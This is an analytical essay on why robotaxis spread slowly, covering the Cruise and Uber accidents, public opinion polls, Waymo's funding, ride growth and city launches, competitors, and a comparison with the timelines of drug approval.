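On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds including that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension automatically ended Cruise's authority from the utilities commission to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise said in a post that day that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, a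 claim the commission called misleading. Cruise soon stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled its cars, according to SFist (2024).

Cruise had already lost some goodwill. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, the department had made it halve its fleet. It is therefore hard to say whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the accident alone if the company had reported it fully.

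Whether Cruise meant to deceive is also disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found no intent to mislead and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. That admission is stronger evidence of Cruise's intent than a report from the company's own lawyers, although Cruise's prompt delivery of the full video to NHTSA is evidence against a planned cover-up.

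### How General Motors came to stop paying

The direct penalties were small relative to Cruise's losses. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $8 million to the injured woman. These payments totaled about $10 million, roughly what Cruise lost every three or four days on average.

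GM had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses on Cruise since 2016, with less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024). In January 2024 GM announced that it would cut spending by about $1 billion that year. Cruise later resumed testing in Arizona with safety drivers, but GM ended its funding for robotaxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market, and did not mention the accident.

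Cruise was losing money long before October 2023, so GM might have given up even without the accident. But after the suspension, Cruise spent heavily for 14 months with no driverless service while Waymo grew. GM probably gave up when it did because of the accident, and might otherwise have continued.

### Did Waymo's dates slip?

In November 2017 Waymo promised the public driverless rides within a few months, but it did not open them to everyone until October 2020, about two and a half years late. The Tempe crash may have made Waymo more cautious, but the dates alone don't show how much of the delay it caused. By 24 April 2018, five weeks after Herzberg's death, Waymo had applied to test driverless cars in California, so the crash did not make Waymo give up on removing the driver.

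Toyota and Nvidia also paused road tests after the Tempe crash. Arizona did not tighten its rules, and the NTSB criticized the state in 2019 for still having no process to review test applications.

The Cruise accident did even less to slow Waymo. San Francisco's city attorney used the suspension to press the utilities commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for driverless companies (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission did not reverse it. In February 2024 its staff put Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles on hold, but they approved it on 1 March. By May Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week, and Cruise, its main rival in San Francisco, was no longer operating there.

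The two accidents set Uber and Cruise back by years. The Tempe accident may account for part of Waymo's two-and-a-half-year delay, but the Cruise accident delayed Waymo little or not at all. Losing two well-funded companies also reduced competition that might have brought driverless service to more cities sooner, but nobody can measure that effect from the dates.

### What surveys show

AAA, the American Automobile Association, regularly asks US drivers whether they would trust riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. Samples are usually about 1,000 people, so a change of less than about five percentage points between polls may be due to chance.

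| Poll released | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% |
| 2017 | About 75% |
| January 2018 | 63% |
| May 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of driverless vehicles rose by ten points after the Tempe accident, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). This brought it back only to about its 2017 level, and by 2021 it was lower than before the accident.

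The Cruise accident had no visible effect on fear of self-driving cars in AAA's polls. The largest jump, from 55 to 68 percent, came months before the accident, in a poll reported by Automotive Fleet (2023), and surprised AAA's director of automotive research. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported that the figure was 66 percent in the next poll after the accident.

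The share of people who say they would trust a self-driving car fell from 19 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in 2024, then rose to 13 percent in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* (sample size 888).

Other polls ask different questions and also find reluctance:

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marist, July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | "How likely would you be to try a self-driving taxi service" if one were available? (Waymo was the example given) | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
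| Gallup, October 2025 | US adults | Which kind of vehicle is safest? | 13% chose fully driverless (18% in 2018) |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |

The Marist wording comes from Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025). The Gallup question is paraphrased from James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, and the Pew question from Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

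Pew found that 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of people who had not. Riding probably reassures some people, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

Estimates of how many people have ridden in a self-driving car also vary. Pew found 5 percent, while Gallup had found 10 percent four months earlier, so wording or sampling must explain much of the gap. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 adults and found about 7 percent.

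Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, while most Americans still said they were afraid or uncomfortable. A robotaxi company does not need a majority to be comfortable, since the 23 percent in Pew's poll who were at least somewhat comfortable represent about 60 million adults, far more than Waymo's few thousand cars could serve. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that the public's impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more people considered using it. Public distrust is more likely to slow driverless cars through politicians and regulators than through a shortage of passengers.

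### A child in Santa Monica, and cars on fire

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation.

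Waymo's comparison covers only the emergency. It doesn't address the harder question of whether a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school would already have been going slower than 17 mph.

Other incidents annoyed or endangered people but added little to the crash statistics. San Francisco kept complaining about driverless cars blocking emergency crews after Cruise left. In 2026 a flood swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, which led to the recall over flooded lanes. Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transport agency, argues that empty robotaxis add traffic and so create conditions for crashes they do not directly cause, according to Mass Transit.

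Some people have attacked self-driving cars. Two of the 37 incidents Uber logged before the Tempe crash involved passing pedestrians damaging its cars. A crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and protesters against immigration raids burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025, after which Waymo suspended service in the area. The Los Angeles fires are weak evidence about road safety, because the protests were about immigration.

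Drivers' unions object mainly to the loss of work. The Teamsters, which represents many truck and delivery drivers, has backed laws requiring a human operator on board. California's legislature passed such a bill for heavy trucks in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. Boston's city council considered a similar requirement for robotaxis in 2025. Such a rule would prohibit driverless service for as long as it was in force.

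Many people outside the unions also worry about jobs. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analyzed a late-2021 survey of 4,631 adults and found that most expected job losses, according to HealthDay (2026). Better crash figures will not resolve that concern. More than 60 percent of respondents also said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car.

### Double standard or earned distrust

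In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) argues that people tolerate deaths caused by human drivers but expect machines to be perfect. He blames many people's belief that they drive better than average, and says that adopting self-driving cars faster could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

The two accidents offer some support for this. More than 6,000 pedestrians died on US roads in 2018, and few of their deaths drew nearly as much attention as Herzberg's. In San Francisco, a human driver hit the woman first and fled, yet the public argument was almost entirely about Cruise.

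Slotkin's figure applies to a distant future, however. At the national rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 6 million miles a week would cause about three or four deaths a year. Saving tens of thousands of lives would require replacing most human driving, and public opinion is only one obstacle to that.

The opposite view is that companies earned the distrust, and that it made the roads safer. Uber had disabled a working emergency brake and barely monitored its safety drivers. After the accident it changed both practices, along with the software that had failed to predict Herzberg's path. Cruise did not tell the state commission that its car had dragged a person until officials pressed for the video. If regulators had accepted its first account, cars that could drag another person would have stayed on the road.

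This explains the officials' decisions better than the double standard does. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident but let Waymo continue. If the state had been demanding perfection from driverless cars in general, it would have stopped both companies.

The double standard fits the polls better. AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and fear rose most before the Cruise accident, so the answers do not reflect what any company concealed. They also barely reflect Waymo's crash record, but most respondents have never ridden in one of its cars and many live far from where it operates. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

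## Cost, money and the spread from city to city

Money explains much of the slow spread of driverless cars after 2020, but little of the wait before then. Far more Americans are willing to ride in a driverless car than Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 could carry, which suggests that cost may be keeping the cars rare more than safety testing is.

### Capital before and after the first driverless service

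Google spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving project from 2009 to 2015, according to testimony in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. That covered the whole period up to the driverless Austin trip. Waymo raised far more after its service opened:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | About $3 billion, its first outside round | |
| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Above $45 billion |
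| February 2026 | $16 billion | $126 billion |
| October 2026 | $5 billion loan | |

About nine-tenths of this $32 billion arrived after Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in October 2020. The table includes Alphabet's share of each round but leaves out its regular spending on the company. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* names three outside firms as leaders of the 2026 round, but $13 billion of the $16 billion came from Alphabet, according to Claims Journal. Alphabet led the 2024 round, having pledged up to $5 billion earlier that year, as Fortune (2024) reported.

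Waymo's orders for cars are better evidence that money didn't hold it back early on. In 2018 it agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars, so it had the backing to build a large fleet. Yet in early 2020 it was providing only 50 to 200 driverless rides a week, because it did not yet trust its software to carry more people without a driver.

Waymo still loses money. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would come to about $300 a ride, but the true figure is uncertain because the division also includes other businesses.

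Lenders have become more willing to finance such losses. Waymo first sought a loan of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus, a credit research firm, and ended up borrowing $5 billion.

### Companies that gave up

Several well-funded companies left the race before or soon after reaching driverless service.

| Company | Date | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | December 2020 | Sold its unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in the buyer | Cutting losses |
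| Lyft | April 2021 | Sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million | Saving about $100 million a year |
| Argo AI | October 2022 | Closed after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it | Ford thought profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off |
| Apple | February 2024 | Cancelled its car project | No public explanation |
| Cruise | December 2024 | Lost General Motors' funding for robotaxis | Time and cost of expanding, and competition |

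These exits only partly support the cost explanation, because Ford's reason was about time as much as money. A company that is still testing pays for engineers, cars and safety drivers but collects almost no fares, so every extra year of testing adds to its losses. Slow testing made the business more expensive, and that drove out companies whose owners could not wait.

Waymo had a more patient owner, but it also cut back, pausing its self-driving truck program in July 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

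### What a car costs and earns

Early self-driving cars carried expensive sensors. The spinning laser scanner on the roof of Google's first cars cost about $75,000. By 2017 Waymo was building its own and said it had cut that cost by more than 90 percent. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, compared the price of a finished Waymo car to a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which costs well over $100,000.

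Waymo designed its sixth-generation system to be cheaper. It uses 13 cameras and 4 laser scanners, compared with 29 cameras and 5 scanners in the fifth-generation system fitted to the Jaguars. Both have 6 radars. The first vehicle to use the new system is the Ojai, a Chinese-made van (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Waymo has not published the van's price.

By a rough calculation, halving the price of a Waymo car would save an amount equal to about a tenth of the revenue it earns. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated Waymo's revenue in February 2026 at $355 million a year, or about $17 a ride at 400,000 rides a week. A car giving 24 rides a day would then earn about $410 a day. If it cost $150,000 and lasted five years, it would lose about $82 of its value each day, and halving its price would save $41 of that.

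A safety driver would cost more than that, because 16 hours a day at $25 an hour comes to $400, nearly everything the car earns in a day. So a robotaxi company cannot make money until it removes the driver, however cheap its cars are, and it cannot safely do that until testing is complete.

Driverless cars still need staff to clean, charge and repair them, collect stranded ones and provide remote assistance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. At $25 an hour, that many full-time workers would cost about $214 a day per car, more than twice the daily cost of a $150,000 vehicle. Cruise's fleet was small, and a larger one should need fewer workers per car, but Waymo doesn't report its ratio.

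Baidu's robotaxis are a rough test of how much car prices matter. In 2024 Baidu introduced the RT6 at about $28,000, perhaps a fifth of the price of Waymo's Jaguars. By October 2025 Baidu was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. The comparison is loose because Chinese fares are much lower, but the cheaper car didn't make Baidu's service spread several times faster.

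### Rides per week and the million-ride target

Waymo's rides have grown very fast since 2023, but the monthly growth rate has fallen steadily since the summer of 2024:

| Date | Paid rides a week | Average growth per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 14% |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 26% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | 8% |
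| March 2026 | 500,000 | 4% |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Unknown |

The figures for May 2024 and March 2026 come from Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the August 2024 figure comes from Mathews's *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024). The April 2025 figure comes from InsideEVs and the December 2025 figure from Sacra.

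Until spring 2026, rides grew about as fast as the fleet. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service*, and more than 3,000 in March 2026. That works out to roughly 170 rides per car each week at both dates. TechCrunch's *Waymo's skyrocketing ridership in one chart* suggests that each car was giving more rides, which may be true over a few months but not over the full year. Building and equipping cars was probably the main limit on growth in that period, so the cost explanation is strongest there.

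In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company would pass one million paid rides a week by the end of the year. To get there, Waymo needed to grow by 8 percent a month from March, as it had during 2025. It will almost certainly miss the target. Alphabet gave no weekly count on its July or October earnings calls, and on 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to FutureSearch.

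California's data allow a better estimate of the national total. Hubbard reported that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record. At the start of that month, Waymo had at least 3,800 cars, at least 2,100 of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. If cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total would have been about 650,000 rides a week. Cars in newer cities were probably less busy, so the real figure was likely lower.

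*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, equivalent to about 920,000 rides a week. It assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. But California recorded only 1.53 million rides statewide in September, including those from more than 900 cars in Los Angeles, so the 1.4 million probably covers the whole state.

Waymo's California cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The company had just raised $16 billion, so a shortage of cars or money doesn't explain the slowdown. Rides fell in July and August, when Waymo had paused its freeway service, and recovered once the service returned. Hubbard also suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, but the freeway pause means that construction zones, a rare road situation, were probably slowing the company.

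### One mile in ten thousand

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or a little under 4 million a week. At that rate, it accounts for 0.006 percent of the American total. At late November's pace of 6 million miles a week, the share is just under 0.01 percent.

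Waymo's cars carry no rider for almost half of their miles in California, so the share of travel that Waymo provides is smaller still. At 500,000 rides a week and California's average of 4.25 miles a ride, passengers travel about 110 million miles a year, or 0.0035 percent of the miles Americans drive. Waymo's total since it began driverless operation had passed 300 million miles by late October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*), a distance that Americans together drive in about 50 minutes.

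To do even 1 percent of US driving, Waymo would need about 410,000 cars, a hundred times today's fleet. That assumes each car drives about 1,500 miles a week, as Waymo's cars do now. At $100,000 each, the cars would cost $41 billion, more than Waymo has raised so far. If its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would reach 1 percent in nearly seven years.

### Opening a new city

Waymo repeats much of the same work in every city. It maps the streets and then tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, as Digital Journal describes for Waymo's planned launch in Germany. Next it gives driverless rides to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. Meanwhile it has to find depots for charging and cleaning the cars, train local emergency crews, and negotiate with places like airports.

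The last stage has become much shorter:

| City | Driverless rides begin for selected riders | Open to anyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Summer 2019 | October 2020 | About 15 months |
| San Francisco | By August 2023 | June 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Nearly 8 months |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |
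| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |

The October dates come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes the September launches, which also included Denver.

The whole process of opening in a new city has become faster too. Waymo announced its plans for Tampa on 20 November 2025 and opened the service to anyone there less than 11 months later. In the Phoenix area, it took about four years to get from the first tests with safety drivers to a service open to anyone. Later cities benefited from software that already worked elsewhere and a crash record that made executives more confident.

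The comparison makes Waymo look somewhat better than it should. Waymo may have mapped Tampa before the announcement, and it has mostly chosen warm cities in states with permissive rules. Mawakana also expected service in Washington, Detroit and Las Vegas during 2026, but none was on Waymo's list of cities on 1 September. Waymo was still testing and collecting data in Tokyo in August, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*.

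Getting permits still takes time in California. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), dated 28 January, Waymo asked the state's utilities commission to approve a larger operating area and its new van, the Ojai. The commission approved the request 198 days later. In the meantime, Waymo could not charge Californians for rides in the van, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026), so it gave them away. Five days after the approval, Waymo opened the van to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

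Waymo can also open in a city without serving it fully. On 1 September, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had about two-thirds of its cars, while Houston and Orlando had little more than 50 each and Tampa a few dozen. A small fleet still needs a depot and local staff, so each new city probably loses money at first. Extending an existing area should be cheaper. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

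### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo's rivals took different routes to driverless service, and most of them started later.

Tesla began with driver assistance in cars it sold to the public. In 2016 it started charging customers for a future "Full Self-Driving" feature, and in 2020 it began letting some of them use the software on city streets while supervising it. Their driving gave Tesla training data without the expense of paying test drivers, and because its cars rely on cameras, it doesn't have to buy laser scanners for them. Tesla launched a paid ride service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car and began removing them in January 2026.

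Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's work on AI foundations, calls this route a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, summarizes the argument that no amount of driving with a human in the car can teach a system what it learns without a human backup. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. Tesla's driverless rides show that the route can lead to a Level 4 service, but not yet that it can lead to a large one.

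Tesla's robotaxis serve large areas but have driven relatively few miles. In Houston alone, their operating area was about 250 square miles in October 2026, five times the size of Waymo's there at the start of September. But by the end of September they had driven only about 2 million driverless miles, fewer than Waymo drives in three days, and their crash record so far looks worse than Waymo's. In California, Tesla offers paid rides under the kind of permit that limousine companies use, and the state does not count them as a driverless service, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

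Zoox designed a vehicle from scratch, with seats that face each other, so it had to build a car and win a federal exemption as well as solve the driving problem. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and paid ones in August 2026, a few weeks after it got the exemption. Its San Francisco rides were still free then.

Chinese companies followed Waymo's approach more closely, using laser scanners, detailed maps and set operating areas, and they moved into other countries early. WeRide and Uber started a paid driverless service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. WeRide and its rival Pony.ai each had about 1,000 robotaxis around the end of that year. The Star reported in August 2026 that Uber and Pony.ai would deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

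| Company | Start of the effort | First paid driverless rides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | October 2020 | About 11 years |
| Cruise | 2013 | June 2022 | About 9 years |
| Baidu | 2013 | August 2022 | About 9 years |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years |
| WeRide | 2017 | 2025 | About 8 years |
| Tesla | 2016 | January 2026 | About 9 years |
| Zoox | 2014 | August 2026 | About 12 years |

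Most later entrants needed two to four years less than Waymo, a modest reduction given that they could buy cheaper sensors and use far better neural networks. Some also had people who had already worked on the problem. Pony.ai's founders, for example, had worked at both Google and Baidu. But no company could rely on Waymo's safety record, so each had to test its own software on its own cars before removing the driver.

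The starting dates are approximate, since Baidu was doing related research earlier and Tesla's date marks a sales announcement. The table includes only companies that reached paid driverless service, so it leaves out Argo AI, which worked for six years, and Apple, which worked for about ten.

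## Driverless cars and new drugs compared

The companies that reached paid driverless rides took 7 to 12 years from when they started. New medicines take about as long to get from the first test in people to approval. The median length of clinical development reached ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which sells health data and runs clinical trials. But the two delays have different causes, so a method that shortens one may do little for the other.

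### How a medicine reaches patients

Drug development begins in the laboratory, where researchers look for a compound that acts on a disease and test it on cells and animals. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test the compound on people. Trials then run in three phases, and after phase 3 the company submits its evidence to the regulator.

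| Stage | Purpose | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Find a compound and check that it is safe enough to try on people | About 5 years at nine US startups |
| Phase 1 | Find doses that a small group of people can tolerate | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that it works in patients, and choose a dose | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group | 3.3 years |
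| Review | The regulator judges the evidence | 1.3 years |
| Monitoring | Watch for harm that the trials missed | As long as the drug is on sale |

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the phase and review times, which add up to 10.5 years for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives the laboratory figure, which is the median time from a company's first financing to its first trial. Those startups took a median of 7.9 years to get from phase 1 to approval.

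For new drugs, as for driverless cars, the length of the lag depends on where the count starts. *Timelines of translational science* reports a median of 8 years in clinical trials, but a median of 36 years from the start of research on a technology to the first approved drug that uses it. Trials began a median of 29 years after the research started.

Drug trial phases run in order because each one depends on the results of the one before. A company can't design a good phase 3 trial until phase 2 has shown which dose to use. The order also limits harm, since only a few people take the drug while doctors know least about it.

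Most drugs fail during development. Only 36 percent of industry trials succeeded in 2025, up from 33 percent the year before, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026). Failures also make the cost of a drug hard to state. *Pharmacological therapies for type 2 diabetes* cites estimates of $1 billion to $2.7 billion, and notes that companies also pay for the compounds they discard. The early costs of Google's self-driving project were similar, at about $1.1 billion up to the Austin trip of 2015.

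### What makes each of them slow

Drug trials are slow partly because the body takes time to show a drug's effect. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* gives an average of 3.9 years for a trial of a cancer or immune-system drug, compared with 1.1 years for a drug for the eyes or ears. Researchers in a cancer trial may have to wait until tumors grow back or patients die, while an eye treatment can show its effect within weeks.

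Some questions about a drug take too long to answer before approval. People with type 2 diabetes, for example, may take a medicine for the rest of their lives. Regulators therefore require an analysis of heart risks before approval, and the company usually runs a dedicated heart trial afterwards.

Biology doesn't explain all of the delay. IQVIA lists three things that slow drug development, which are the time it takes to enroll patients, the length of the trials, and the gaps between them. ITIF (2024), a technology policy institute, published a presentation that calls these gaps "white space" and reports that they have grown. A company could shorten them by preparing each trial before the last one ends, but it would waste the money spent on preparation whenever the earlier trial failed, which happens often.

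A drug's effect on a slow disease is slow to appear, but a car crash is apparent immediately. Testing driverless cars takes a long time because serious crashes are rare, so a larger fleet shortens the wait. Ten thousand cars can cover the same miles as a hundred cars in a hundredth of the time.

Repairs are harder to speed up with money. Engineers can work on many faults at once, but they have to find, fix and retest each one in that order, and even with a bigger budget they can't confirm that a fix works until the cars have met the situation again. Waymo repaired its construction-zone fault in June 2026, but its cars were entering closed lanes again in November.

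### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much a drug's development can be shortened. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* examined ten years of European registrations and found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. The vaccines from BioNTech/Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen took eight months.

Companies saved time by overlapping the phases. Governments ordered doses before the results were in, so manufacturing did not have to wait for approval, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Very large trials also gave results sooner, for a reason that applies equally to cars:

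time needed ≈ events needed / (rate of events × number of participants)

BioNTech and Pfizer planned to run the final analysis of their vaccine trial once 164 participants had caught Covid-19. With about 44,000 volunteers and a fast-spreading virus, they passed that number less than four months after the large trial began. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, they would have needed about ten times as long. The time a fleet of self-driving cars needs to collect its evidence depends in the same way on the number of cars and how often they crash.

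Enrolling more people could not shorten every step. The FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the participants after their last dose, because side effects can take weeks to appear. The eight months also exclude decades of earlier research on the vaccine technologies. A company has much less to gain from a huge trial if the disease is rare or develops over years.

Even these trials were too small to reveal the rarest harms. In April 2021 US officials paused the Janssen vaccine after six cases of an unusual blood clot in about 6.8 million doses, roughly one in a million. Janssen had given the vaccine to about 22,000 people in its main trial. By the zero-failure formula, a trial of that size with no cases rules out only rates above one in 7,300. Officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning. As with driverless cars, the rarest harms of a drug become visible only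 after release.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | New drug | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of waiting | The pace of the disease, enrollment, and gaps between trials | The rarity of serious crashes, and repeated repairs |
| Can tests side by side shorten it? | Partly, if enough patients exist | Yes for counting crashes, much less for repairs |
| Who must approve it? | A national regulator, before sale | Depends on the state: the company itself in Arizona in 2020, two agencies in California |
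| What follows a failure? | The company usually drops the drug | Engineers change the software |
| May it change after approval? | Rarely, and important changes need review | Yes, often every few months |
| What does one approval cover? | A whole country or the European Union, for stated diseases | A stated operating area |

Waymo waited about 14 months in total for California to decide on two of its permits, nearly as long as the roughly 16 months a drug review takes. But the FDA's reviewers examine trial data and can reject a drug that doesn't work, while California largely let companies certify their own cars until it tightened its rules in April 2026.

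A more important difference is how each product can be repaired. A chemist can alter a failed molecule, but the result is a new drug that needs new trials. Even a change in manufacturing can add years. The antibiotic oritavancin had the longest development time in the European study, at 223 months. An earlier applicant had withdrawn its application, and the manufacturing process needed several adjustments. By contrast, Waymo installed its construction-zone fix across its fleet in under two weeks.

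Because a driverless car's software is easy to repair, the evidence may no longer describe the current product. A patient who takes an approved tablet gets the same substance that the trial tested, whereas a robotaxi passenger may ride with software that is a few weeks old. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault into cars that already had a good record, as if a drugmaker had changed a formula without repeating the trial.

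A drug's approved use is somewhat like a robotaxi's operating area. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug for a second kind of cancer usually needs another trial. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses its label doesn't mention, but a robotaxi company can't legally send its cars outside the area on its permit. A drug approval also covers more territory than a robotaxi permit, since one European authorization applies in every member state.

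A driverless car company may also have to suspend a service it has already launched. Waymo has had to stop its freeway rides twice since it began offering them in November 2025. Within days after the second stop, it issued another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

Approved drugs suffer setbacks less easily than driverless cars do, but those setbacks are harder to reverse. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The drug never came back because the risk came from the molecule itself. Waymo's freeway service stopped twice in a year because its cars kept making the same kind of mistake, but it resumed once and may do so again.

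### Releasing too early and releasing too late

Anyone who decides when to release a risky product can make two mistakes. They can release a harmful product, which injures people who use it or stand near it, or hold back a good one, which leaves people with something worse, such as an untreated disease or a drunk driver. Longer testing makes the first mistake less likely but the second more harmful.

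Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that the product is harmful. A harmful product would cost H lives a month, and a good one would save B. Releasing it now does better on average than waiting if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Even when this holds, waiting can be right if another month of testing is likely to expose a harmful product. The size of the release doesn't change whether B or H is larger, because a fleet a hundred times smaller divides both by a hundred. The argument for releasing in stages is that a small fleet limits the damage if the official is wrong and still produces evidence.

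People notice the harm from releasing a product too early much more than the harm from releasing it too late. Victims of an early release can be identified and can sue, while people who die because of a delay usually never learn that a better product existed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving too soon, which is the core of the argument about "drug lag".

That argument grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Under a 1938 law, a US company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object on safety grounds within a set time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to clear the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a drug works and to get FDA approval before selling it.

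In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new medicines were reaching British patients before American ones. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the number had also fallen in Britain, which had no such law at the time, so the law could not explain the whole decline. American patients did gain from a lag in the case of thalidomide.

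The later record only partly supports the drug-lag argument. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for deadlines on its reviews. Median review times had ranged from 21 to 29 months before then, compared with about 16 months in 2011 to 2020. Over a longer period, the three phases of trials grew from about 6.5 years to 9.2, so the whole process got slower even though the FDA's review got faster. The FDA still influences the length of trials through the evidence it demands, but a faster final decision could save at most the 1.3 years that review takes.

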